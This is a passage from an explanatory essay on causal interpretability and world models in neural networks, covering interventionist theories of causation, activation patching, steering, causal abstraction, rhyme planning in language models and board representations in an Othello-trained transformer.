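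In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) also argue that language models learn associations from passive text, and they warn that even a world model trained on passive data may learn spurious correlations. Yet in their own experiment, they described a new game, FLUX, entirely in ordinary language and turned the rules into a working simulator, so the text contained enough information to work out what each move would do. Agents that trained in the simulator won about 79% of their games, compared with 11% for language models that played from text. This gap is weak evidence about what language models can learn from text, because the agents had practised the game and could see its exact state.

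### What robust agents must know

We can also start with an agent that already copes well with interventions and ask what it must know. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) imagine an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision, which earns it some utility. Someone then makes a *local intervention*, which changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing a needle at "low" or adding 2 to every reading. They might also choose among several such changes at random, with fixed probabilities. The agent learns what the change or mixture of changes is, but gets no practice in the altered environment.

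Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such mixture, we can work out the causal graph and the probabilities from its decisions. The result covers every variable that can affect the agent's utility, including those it never observes. If the agent's utility is within a small amount δ of the best possible, we can still recover an approximate model, but the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be lost. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model of the environment has enough information to decide well after these interventions.

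The main trick in the proof is to find the point at which the best decision changes. Imagine a sailor who earns a point for staying in port on a stormy day or sailing on a calm one. We tell her that someone has pushed the needle to "low", and that a machine will force a storm on a random share q of days. The chance of a storm is then

q + (1 − q) × 0.305

She should stay in port if this is more than ½, which happens once q exceeds about 0.28. We can recover the 0.305 by raising q and noting when her decision changes. A sailor who relied on 0.90 would stay in port even when q was zero.

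The theorem has several assumptions:

- Each variable has finitely many possible values, and the set of variables includes every common cause of two or more of them.
- The agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its utility. This is true of a forecaster but not of a robot that moves things around.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment. This excludes tasks like that of the fixed putter, where one decision is always best.
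- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions. In one exception, a variable affects how widely the outcomes vary but not their average, so changing it never changes the best decision.

Richens and Everitt expect they could relax the second assumption. The later theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues covers agents that do affect their environment, but only if they can see its full state. In simulations of 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, the model Richens and Everitt recovered was less accurate when the agent's decisions were worse.

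They call their result a more precise, causal version of Conant and Ashby's theorem, and it rules out the trivial regulators. But it applies only to an agent that copes with interventions on every variable. They expect to recover only part of the model from an agent that copes with fewer. The theorem also doesn't give a way to learn causes from passive data. An agent cannot be this robust if its training data and built-in assumptions leave the causes undetermined. Like the later theorem, it shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that any internal structure represents the pressure.

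### Circularity and impossible interventions

Critics call Woodward's account circular because it defines causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. He accepts that it does not reduce causation to anything non-causal. However, none of his four requirements for an intervention refers to whether X causes Y, so we can check them before using the experiment to find out whether it does. For example, to test whether a barometer's needle affects the weather, we need to know how the needle was moved and what else could affect the weather.

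Pearl's definition of an intervention is more vulnerable to the charge of circularity than Woodward's, because it requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact, including any that connects X to Y. Woodward's account is also circular, but it still has substantive implications. For instance, it implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, which is incompatible with theories that require a cause to transfer energy to its effect.

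Some causes are also impossible to manipulate in practice. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but anything massive enough to move the moon might also pull on the sea directly, which would break the second requirement. Woodward replies that the intervention need not be physically possible. We can use Newton's theory to calculate what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed, and that is enough to make sense of the causal claim. He replies similarly to Cartwright's complaint that he reduces causation to a single test, arguing that observational data can support a claim about what an intervention would do even if nobody can carry it out.

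There is a good reason to keep the four requirements: without them, simply setting a variable to a new value in an equation can lead us to mistake an effect for a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* attributes a proposal of this kind, which drops the requirements and only sets values, to Alexander Reutlinger. But an equation that gives the tides in terms of the moon's pull can be rearranged to give the moon's pull in terms of the tides. If setting values were enough, we could conclude that the tides cause the moon's pull. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* credits this point to Christopher Hitchcock. The requirements block that conclusion, because an intervention on the tides that met them would not change the moon's pull.

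This objection matters less for neural networks, because an experimenter can set any activation to any value. But a language model may represent things that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon, and then we need a trusted theory to work out what the model's answers should be.

### Variables that summarise other variables

The most serious difficulty for neural networks arises when variables are related by definition. Suppose two units have activations a and b, and an investigator thinks their average, m = (a + b)/2, represents the marker's position in the row of five cells. To show that m causes the network's report, she must intervene on m. But a and b also cause the report, so it seems she must leave them unchanged to meet Woodward's fourth requirement. This is impossible, because m cannot change unless a or b does. By this reasoning, neither m nor any other quantity that summarises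 activations causes anything.

This is a version of Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which aims to show that mental properties cause nothing if they depend on physical properties without being identical to them. Woodward (2011) argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that such properties can be causes. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) rejects the demand to hold the lower-level variables fixed and allows an intervention on the higher-level variable to change them at the same time. This is reasonable because the fourth requirement is meant to exclude rival explanations. The pressure is a rival to the barometer reading as an explanation of storms, but a change in a and b is how a change in m happens.

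Not everyone accepts this reply. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) discusses Alexander Gebharter's argument that the exclusion argument follows from the theory of causal Bayesian networks, the probabilistic graphs that interventionism relies on. In our example, once we know a and b, m adds no information about the report. Gebharter (2024) still describes interventionism as an especially promising framework for reconstructing the exclusion argument. An interventionist can answer that a graph should not treat m as a separate variable alongside a and b, since no one could set all three independently. But then we have to choose a level of description, and the theory does not determine which one.

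Woodward's reply also makes interventions on m ambiguous, because there are many ways to change an average. Suppose that a is 3 and b is 5, so m is 4, and the investigator wants to set it to 2. Three of her options are:

| New a | New b | New m | Report if the network uses m | Report if the network uses only a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

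If she tried only the first option, she would conclude that m controls the report, even if the network ignored b. If every way of setting m to 2 produces the same report, she has good reason to treat m as a cause. If the report depends on how she sets m to 2, then setting m to 2 has no definite effect, and she should look for a variable that has one.

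## Responding to intervention: experiments on networks

An experimenter can overwrite any activation in a neural network and let the rest of the computation continue. Researchers do this in four common ways, which test increasingly specific predictions.

*Ablation* disables a structure. The experimenter sets its activations to zero, to their average, or to the values they take on unrelated inputs, and checks whether the output gets worse. If it does, the structure mattered, but we still don't know what it did.

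*Adding a direction*, also called steering, pushes the activations h along a direction v that the experimenter associates with some concept:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the activations are pushed along the direction v, which is often the difference between the average activations on text that expresses the concept and on text that doesn't. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, as Radford and colleagues found when they fixed the value of their sentiment unit.

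*Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a common way to score it. The experimenter runs a "clean" prompt that produces some behaviour and a "corrupted" prompt that does not, copies some activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, and calculates

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

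A recovery of 1 means that the copied activations restored the behaviour completely, and 0 means that they restored none of it.

An *interchange intervention* copies activations in the same way, and Geiger and colleagues note that people sometimes call it activation patching. The difference is that the experimenter first writes down a simple causal model of the computation and works out what it predicts for each swap, then checks whether the network's output agrees.

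An experiment on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why specific predictions are better. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed the activity associated with Dallas, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the activity associated with Texas with activity for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Far fewer hypotheses predict a change to "Sacramento" than predict only that damaging part of the network will change the answer.

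### Swapping states on the row

In the row of five cells, an interchange intervention can show whether a structure holds the marker's position or a count. The marker starts in cell 2. After R, R, R it is in cell 4, but the count is 5. We copy the structure's value from this run into a second run, in which the network has read L, L. We then feed in one more L. If the structure holds the position, the marker moves left from cell 4 and the network will report 3. If it holds the count, the count falls from 5 and the network will report 4. If the rest of the network doesn't use the structure at all, the network will report 0, the marker's position after L, L, L.

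Simpler changes to the run that began L, L don't separate the first two hypotheses:

| Change after L, L | Report if the structure is the position | Report if it is the count | Report if it is an unused copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the value to its average, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Add 1 to the value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the value from R, R, R | 4 | 4 (trimmed from 5) | 0 |
| Copy the value from R, R, R, then feed in L | 3 | 4 | 0 |

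A report of 0 would be harder to interpret in a transformer, because a transformer can attend to earlier moves. It might recompute the cell from L, L, L instead of using the swapped value, even if it normally uses that value for something else. The experimenter would then have to swap the activations at the earlier moves too.

### Causal abstraction

A post by Stanford AI Lab illustrates the general method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds two of them to get an intermediate sum, S, and then adds the third. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, S is 4 and the answer is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, S is 9 and the answer is 15. If the hypothesis is right, replacing S in the first calculation with the 9 from the second should change the first answer to 9 + 5 = 14. To test this, we run the network on both sets of inputs and copy the activations that we think hold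 S from the second run into the first. If the network then outputs 14, that is evidence that those activations play the role of S.

If the network and the simple model agree after every matching intervention, the simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the simple model. L_i is the network after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the simple model. "Run" gives the values of all the variables at the end of the computation, and τ translates the network's activations into the simple model's variables. We get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and translate the result with τ, or translate the intervention with ω and make it on the simple model.

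A real network's output seldom matches a simple model's after every swap, so researchers measure *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the two outputs match. According to the Stanford AI Lab, a network can do its task perfectly and still score below 100% on this measure.

A high accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose we test the hypothesis that a network tracks the position when it actually uses the trimmed count. There are eight possible runs of three moves. If we copy the value from each into another run and then feed in either L or R, we get sixteen swaps. The network's output matches the position hypothesis on fourteen of them, so the wrong hypothesis has an accuracy of 87.5%. It fails only on R, R, R followed by L and on L, L, L followed by R, which are the only two cases where the hypotheses predict different outputs.

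Experimenters must also find the right activations to swap, and a large network has a vast number of candidates. Stanford AI Lab suggests using probes to narrow the search. Researchers who can train the network themselves can also train it to give the answers that the simple model predicts after swaps, so that it acquires the structure they want.

Networks often spread a variable over many units that also carry other variables. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. It outputs "yes" for two squares and two circles, and also for a square with a circle and a star with a moon. The simple model compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find sets of units that held these two intermediate results, but they did find the results after rotating the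 space of activations in one layer, which means describing the same activations with a new set of axes.

### Planned rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have settled on "rabbit" before it started the line.

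To find out, the researchers approximated the model's neurons with 30 million features, artificial units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model produced a particular output. The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. There, features for the sounds "it" and "eet" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

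The graph describes the approximation, so it is only a hypothesis about the model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activity of features in the original model, after they had already decided how to label and group the features. They made four kinds of change:

1. They suppressed the features for the planned words and rhyme sounds at the line break, or injected features for others. The probabilities of possible last words changed strongly.
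2. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green", a feature from another poem, at each position in turn. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.
3. They suppressed "rabbit" to see whether the plan affected the middle of the line, where "like" prepares for a comparison. The model chose a different transition that suited "habit".
4. They injected "rabbit" or "green" and let the model write the whole line again. In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

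After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model with "green" injected wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense as a description of moonlight, so the model did not just attach "green" to the line it would otherwise have written. But it does not rhyme with "light". Injecting "green" shows that the feature can determine how a line ends, but suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that the model normally uses such features.

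The experiments also don't show exactly what the features stand for. In one published example, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", which suggests that the feature carries some of the word's meaning, not only its spelling or sound.

The experiments also do not show that the model always plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the rest, or the approximation may have missed the relevant features. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes.

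A plan is an unusual internal model because its target is the network's own future output. The condition therefore means nearly the same thing whether it is read as being about the target or about the network. If changing the plan changes the line to match, the plan has affected the network's output, which is also the plan's target.

### Rhymes in other models

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no evidence of planning when another model, Google's small Gemma-2-2B, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The paper's working hypothesis is that cues of sound and theme combine late in the line to select the rhyme.

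In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In the largest model of each family, linear probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at the next position. Ma and Rui then patched activations, copying them from a run on one first line into a run on another with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line rhymed with the first line the activations came from.

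In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at the line break produced the other rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer (95% interval: 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, even though probes could read the rhyme there. Both models continued to rely on the last word of the first line. The line break in a poem may therefore contain the rhyme only because the network has gathered information about nearby words, just as the row network could hold a copy of the position that nothing uses.

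Gemma-3-27B relied on the first line's last word in its early layers and switched to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this switch to five attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, so testing heads only one at a time would have missed their role. Patching the five together produced the other rhyme 46% of the time, and a more selective method that isolated the route from the last word through those heads produced it 57% of the time.

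*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and finds that steering works in all of them. This is compatible with Ma and Rui's results if most models keep the information at the first line's last word. But then it is less clear that the information is a plan, because a model may store the sound of "grab it", which it has already read, and not select "rabbit" or "habit" until the end of the next line. Ma and Rui's result for Gemma-3-27B has the same limitation, because they counted any word with the right rhyme. Injecting "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku was a more specific test, since only one word counted as a success.

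A plan should also shape the words before the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this in Qwen-3 models by taking rhyme features from a different couplet and multiplying their activity by 7. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme, but their earlier words showed little sign of preparing for it.

### When an edit has no effect

An edit can fail even if the structure it targets matters to the network. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why. They measure how much a small push along a direction raises the total probability of the words that express a concept, and show that

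change in probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

*Capacity* is how sensitive the output is to movement in that direction. *Alignment* is the correlation between the push's effects on possible next words and whether those words express the concept. *Responsiveness* depends on the context. If the concept's words currently have a total probability of q, it equals

√(q(1 − q))

This is 0.5 when q is 50% but about 0.1 when q is 1%. The same push therefore has a much smaller effect in a context where the concept's words would be out of place.

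Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models. An edit had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, an edit could make the concept less likely. The output was sensitive to only about 1% of the available directions in any one context, and these directions changed with the context.

Probes are not designed to find the sensitive directions. The directions linear probes found had more capacity than random ones, but steering directions based on the difference between averages had 26% more capacity than the probes' directions. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to the sensitive directions, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while the probes became only 3% less accurate at detecting concepts. So if steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the network may still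 use the concept, and the experimenter may have chosen the wrong direction or the wrong context.

### When an edit misleads

An edit can also produce the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Many edits put a network into states it would never reach by itself. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym instead of an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject the synonym features at six times their normal activity. Shafran and Geva found that while the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability their edits added went to words already among the most likely 2.5%. Stronger edits could promote other words but made the text less fluent. The results may then show how a disrupted network behaves instead of how it normally works.

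Interchange interventions reduce this problem because they use only values that the network has produced on real inputs. But they can still combine those values in new ways. After we copy the value from R, R, R into the run that began L, L, one part of the network has a state from the first run and the rest has a state from the second.

A subtler failure can occur when we copy only one direction. Imagine that a network on the row has three units:

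- Unit a holds the marker's position, but nothing uses it.
- Unit b is always 0 on ordinary runs, but the network would respond if it changed.
- Unit c holds the position that the network actually uses.

The network reports c + 2b. On ordinary runs b is 0, so the report equals the position. The sum a + b also equals the position, so a probe might well pick it out. An experimenter then swaps a + b between runs, splitting the change equally between the two units:

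| Run | a | b | c | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After L, L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After R, R | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| After L, L, with a + b copied from R, R | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The report changes from 0 to 4, as it would if the network used a + b as the position. The same happens for every pair of runs, so the hypothesis passes every swap of this kind. But a has no effect, and b contributes nothing unless an experimenter interferes. The swap works through a dormant pathway, which exists in the network but is inactive on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" in 2023.

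We can expose the illusion by examining the units separately. Changing a alone does nothing, and b never varies on ordinary runs. Swapping the whole state also avoids the problem, because b is 0 in both runs. Intervening along the direction still controls the report, so the illusion is a serious problem for explaining the network but not necessarily for steering it.

### When every algorithm fits

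If experimenters can search for variables after rotating the activations, they could also use more complicated, non-linear maps. But with no limit on the map, causal abstraction becomes almost trivial. Sutter and colleagues proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). As Geiger and colleagues summarise the theorem, it applies to any network that

- gives the right output for every input in the task,
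- is large enough for the algorithm to fit inside it, and
- has layers that preserve nearly all the information they receive.

For every algorithm that solves the task, some map then makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

A network on the row could meet the test for tracking a position without ever updating one. Say its early layers just copy the list of moves, and its last layer looks up the resulting cell in a table. We can group the lists by the cell they end in and call each group a position. We "set the position to 4" by replacing the list with R, R. If we then feed in L, the list becomes R, R, L and the network correctly outputs 3. The position hypothesis passes, but we calculated the positions ourselves when we grouped the lists. Putnam used the same trick to find the row of cells in a warming rock, but this version also survives interventions.

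Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that such a map is still useful, because it shows how to control the network in terms of the algorithm, and how to change one variable of the algorithm while leaving the others alone. On Woodward's view, this is much of what we want from an explanation. They are even inclined to accept that the network implements the algorithm. But we can only use a map for control if we can find it, and Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding suitable maps in practice and could not find them for networks with several layers.

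More importantly, they point out that we usually want an explanation to cover inputs we haven't tested. If a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike in the relevant way, we expect her to do the same with arrows. A map fitted to old inputs may not work for new ones. In the row, the groups we make for lists of up to three moves don't determine where a list of four belongs. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we need maps that suit the way the system works and learns. For neural networks, linear maps may be a good choice. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that variables located with linear maps help predict how a language model will behave on altered versions of a task.

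This reply makes the result of an interchange intervention depend on an assumption about the network. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that linear maps don't always work. Some small networks that repeat sequences of symbols store them in a non-linear form, in which a direction stands for a symbol and the magnitude along that direction stands for the symbol's place in the sequence. The researchers knew of no such case among the causal variables of large pretrained language models. This is some reason to prefer linear maps for those models, but a failed search with linear maps does not prove that a variable is absent.

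### Edits that move

A change to an internal model should have consequences over time. If a network predicts a ball's path and we edit its representation of the ball's velocity, it should predict a different position at every later step. A recurrent network updates its whole state at each step, so the edit might fade, or it might continue in a form we no longer recognise.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed such edits in a recurrent network that predicts how two objects move. The network's state consists of 192 numbers. Their earlier work had shown that a single change along four directions in that state could alter an object's velocity and redirect the predictions for the next 12 steps. In the new experiments, they compared the edited run with the original to see where the difference went.

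In the three networks Chen and Liu examined, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the squared difference caused by the edit still lay along its original four directions after one step. Chen and Liu also calculated how each network's own update rule would carry those directions forward. The resulting directions contained 87% to 97% of the squared difference after one step and 88% to 98% after 12 steps. When they restarted the network with only the difference predicted by this calculation, it kept a substantial part of the edit's effect on later predictions.

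In the row example, a network could hold the marker's position in one unit after an even number of moves and in another after an odd number. If we edit the first unit and feed in L, the change moves to the second. An experimenter who watched only the first unit would think the network had discarded the edit, although its reports would still reflect it. Chen and Liu's network is small and its world is simple, so we don't yet know whether edits to larger models also stay compact as they move.

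### Error bounds

Experimenters usually report the average result of a limited number of interventions, and the average could be quite different on another sample. Asiaee gives a simple bound. If each test has a score between 0 and 1 and the tests are independent, then with probability 1 − δ the average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value, where n is the number of tests. To get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, an experimenter needs 738 tests.

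For the planned rhymes, if we count each of the 25 poems as one test, the bound is about 27 points, so the 70% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 97%. The bound is cautious, and the real uncertainty is probably smaller. Even 43% would be impressive, because a random line of poetry rarely ends in "green" or "rabbit". But 25 poems are too few to distinguish a method that works half the time from one that works almost always.

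The bound also assumes that the experimenter chose the number of tests in advance. If she keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, she will tend to overstate the success rate. Asiaee gives wider bounds that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. After 738 tests, the simplest of these is about 11 points instead of 5. A more complicated method accounts for how much the scores vary, and it reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

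A bound applies only to the kind of swap the experimenter sampled, so it can't correct for a poor choice of interventions. In the row, the position hypothesis was right on 87.5% of swaps when we used all eight runs of three moves. If we use only R, R, R and L, L, L, it is right on 50%. Both figures are correct, but they cover different sets of swaps. Asiaee therefore asks experimenters to state which inputs and interventions their figure covers. They may still concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, as long as they give those swaps less weight in the average.

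### From evidence to claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Pearl's three levels to sort out what these experiments can support. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Experiment | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusals from activations | We can read refusal from this layer | This layer produces the refusal |
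| Intervention | Changing the activations makes refusals more common | Changing this layer affects refusals on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, and it will work on new prompts |
| Counterfactual | We find a change that would have made the model refuse one particular request | The change would have worked in this case | The change would work for other requests |

Ablation, steering and patching all provide evidence at the second level. Joshi and colleagues warn against two common ways of overstating it. A successful patch shows that the patched part is sufficient to change the output, but not that the network needs that part, since another might have had the same effect. Successful steering doesn't establish that the network represents a concept, because the direction may mix several concepts or rely on a shortcut that the network doesn't normally take.

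In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence the papers gave. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, because the figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which researchers use loosely.

They also say that counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a network's own activations. We can't repeat yesterday's weather with a higher pressure, but we can find out what a network would have done with a different value in one unit by running it again on the same prompt and changing only that activation. Asiaee points out that the input and the intervention completely determine a network's output.

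To work out what a network would have done if it had represented a different position or planned a different word, we have to know which activations make up the position or the plan, and which ways of changing them count as changing only that. Joshi and colleagues argue that experiments can settle this only if the relevant quantities vary separately. If two concepts always change together in the data, we can't tell from those data which one a direction in the activations stands for.

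## A network trained on Othello moves, tested on all four conditions

In the board game Othello, one disc can change colour while the other squares stay the same, and the rules then determine exactly which moves become legal or illegal. We can therefore test a network that plays Othello against all four conditions.

A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at E3, the black discs on E3 and E5 trap the white disc on E4, which turns black. White can then play D3, F3 or F5.

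Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square that is empty at the start. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to C5. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves. In new games, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A second network, trained on about 112,000 human championship games, chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

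Memorising games cannot explain the first result. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that left out one of them, C5. None of the test games were in its training data, but it still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

### Reading the board

To look for a representation of the board in the network, the team trained a probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white. Linear probes always got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's seventh layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong.

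The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this did not impress her, because a non-linear probe might have worked out the board itself from activations that merely stored the moves. The result for the untrained network is partial evidence against this objection, because its activations also preserve some information about the moves, and the probe could not work out the board from that. But training might have taught the network to store the moves more neatly without computing anything from them.

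Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got better results by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes then classified 99.5% of squares correctly, making about one mistake every three boards.

The change of labels matters because a linear probe cannot convert one set into the other. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. This is a version of XOR, which no linear function can compute. If the network stores "mine" and "yours", a linear probe for colours can find the empty squares but can do little better than chance on the colours of the discs. About 53% of squares are empty in an average position, so such a probe should be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time. The linear colour probes in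 the two studies were right about 75% to 80% of the time.

Mitchell changed her mind after this result, and she and her collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. Some of the probe's accuracy still comes from the input. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, measured how many errors a probe avoids compared with always guessing the most common state of each square. A linear probe of the raw list of moves avoided 79% of these errors, and a linear probe of the trained network avoided 97.5%. When they trained networks on versions of the game in which discs never change colour, the two kinds of probe were equally accurate. So the network mainly adds the effect of these colour changes to what is already in the input.

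### Changing one square

Suppose Black has opened at E3, and an experimenter edits the network's activations so that the probe reads E4 as white instead of black. If the network uses this board to find legal moves, it should stop predicting F3 and start predicting C4, E2 and E6, while D3 and F5 remain legal. No real game could produce this position, because Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white.

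Li and colleagues tested 2,000 edits to single squares, half of which produced boards that no legal game could reach. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe's output matched the new board. They repeated the edit in several successive layers because the layer after an edited one tended to restore the original disc from information the edit had not changed.

Each edit was scored by taking as many of the network's top-ranked moves as there were legal moves on the new board, then adding the number of illegal moves included to the number of legal moves missed. Without the edits, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the possible boards and 2.59 on the impossible ones. With the edits, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The impossible boards are a particularly good test because the network could not have learned which moves follow them by memorising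 games.

Nanda and colleagues achieved similar results by simply adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Changing a disc's colour reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc, which never happens in Othello, reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

These experiments edited several layers, which might have forced a result the network would not normally produce. But Brodjian and colleagues found that a linear edit at one point, about halfway through their own network, was enough. Edits closer to the output failed, apparently because the network had already used the board to find the legal moves. Their main tests covered only the next move, though an edit could persist through later moves if they also rewrote the history.

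They then trained networks on three simpler versions of Othello. Two let players put a disc next to any disc of their own colour without trapping anything, and two had no flips. In the table, the edit score runs from −1, if the network's predictions still match the original board, to +1, if they match the edited one.

| Rules | Errors a linear probe avoids | Score for linear edits |
|---|---|---|
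| Standard | 97.5% | +0.82 |
| Easier placement, with flips | 94.7% | +0.35 |
| Easier placement, no flips | 98.8% | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 100% | −0.95 |

The two middle edit scores varied considerably between training runs, but probe-based edits did not meet the researchers' standard for success in any of the simpler games. This makes sense in the last game, where each square can only ever hold one colour, so the network never needs to represent a disc's colour separately from its position.

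The third game is more surprising, because its legal moves depend on the colours. A probe could read the board almost perfectly, yet moving the activations along the probe's directions did not produce the right moves. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the full rules leave fewer ways to predict moves without computing the board. But a failed probe-based edit doesn't prove that a network cannot use a board. The researchers also trained a separate network to produce suitable activations for any given board, and replaced the original activations with these. This met their standard in the game with easier placement and flips (+0.66). In the third game it worked well (+0.86) only when they trained the separate network for a single point in the game.

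### A board assembled from local rules

The edits show that the network uses its board, but not how it computes the board. The network cannot update the board one move at a time, as a person would from the four starting discs, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It has to combine information from the whole list of moves in a few steps.

Finding the empty squares is easy, because a square is occupied once its token has appeared in the list. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention heads collect this information. A probe can then tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to one player's moves, as we would expect if the network labels discs "mine" and "yours". The network also represents which discs the latest move has flipped. When the researchers edited this representation, the average number of mistakes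 fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the representation also affects the network's predictions.

Working out a disc's owner is harder. In 2024, students in a training programme Nanda had set up concluded that the network does this with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules about small parts of the board. Mitchell describes one rule carried out by a single unit: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". This is right when the move at A4 has trapped discs on B4 and C4 against the same player's disc on D4. The discs are "yours" because they all belong to the player who just moved, who is the next player's opponent.

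The rule can also be wrong. Suppose a player moves at A4 when they already own B4 and their opponent owns C4, and the move traps only a disc on A5. Neither B4 nor C4 flips, but the rule still marks C4 as belonging to the player who moved. Other rules then have to outweigh the mistake.

The rule about A4 changes the network's representation of three squares, so it helps to build the board. Such rules would compete with a board model if they instead led directly from the list of moves to the next legal move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) likewise describes a network that first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. In the second step, other units check for arrangements that make a move legal. The edits support this order, since changing the represented board changes the predicted moves.

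The rules therefore seem to implement the board model, at least for most of the game. In the row of five cells, a network could similarly find the marker's position from its last visit to an end, without following every move. But the rules are local, so the network has to learn similar ones many times. A rule about A4, B4, C4 and D4, for example, does not apply to any other line. We should also expect mistakes in unusual positions where several rules are wrong at once. The board model explains why the network usually predicts legal moves, but we would need the rules to explain many of its errors.

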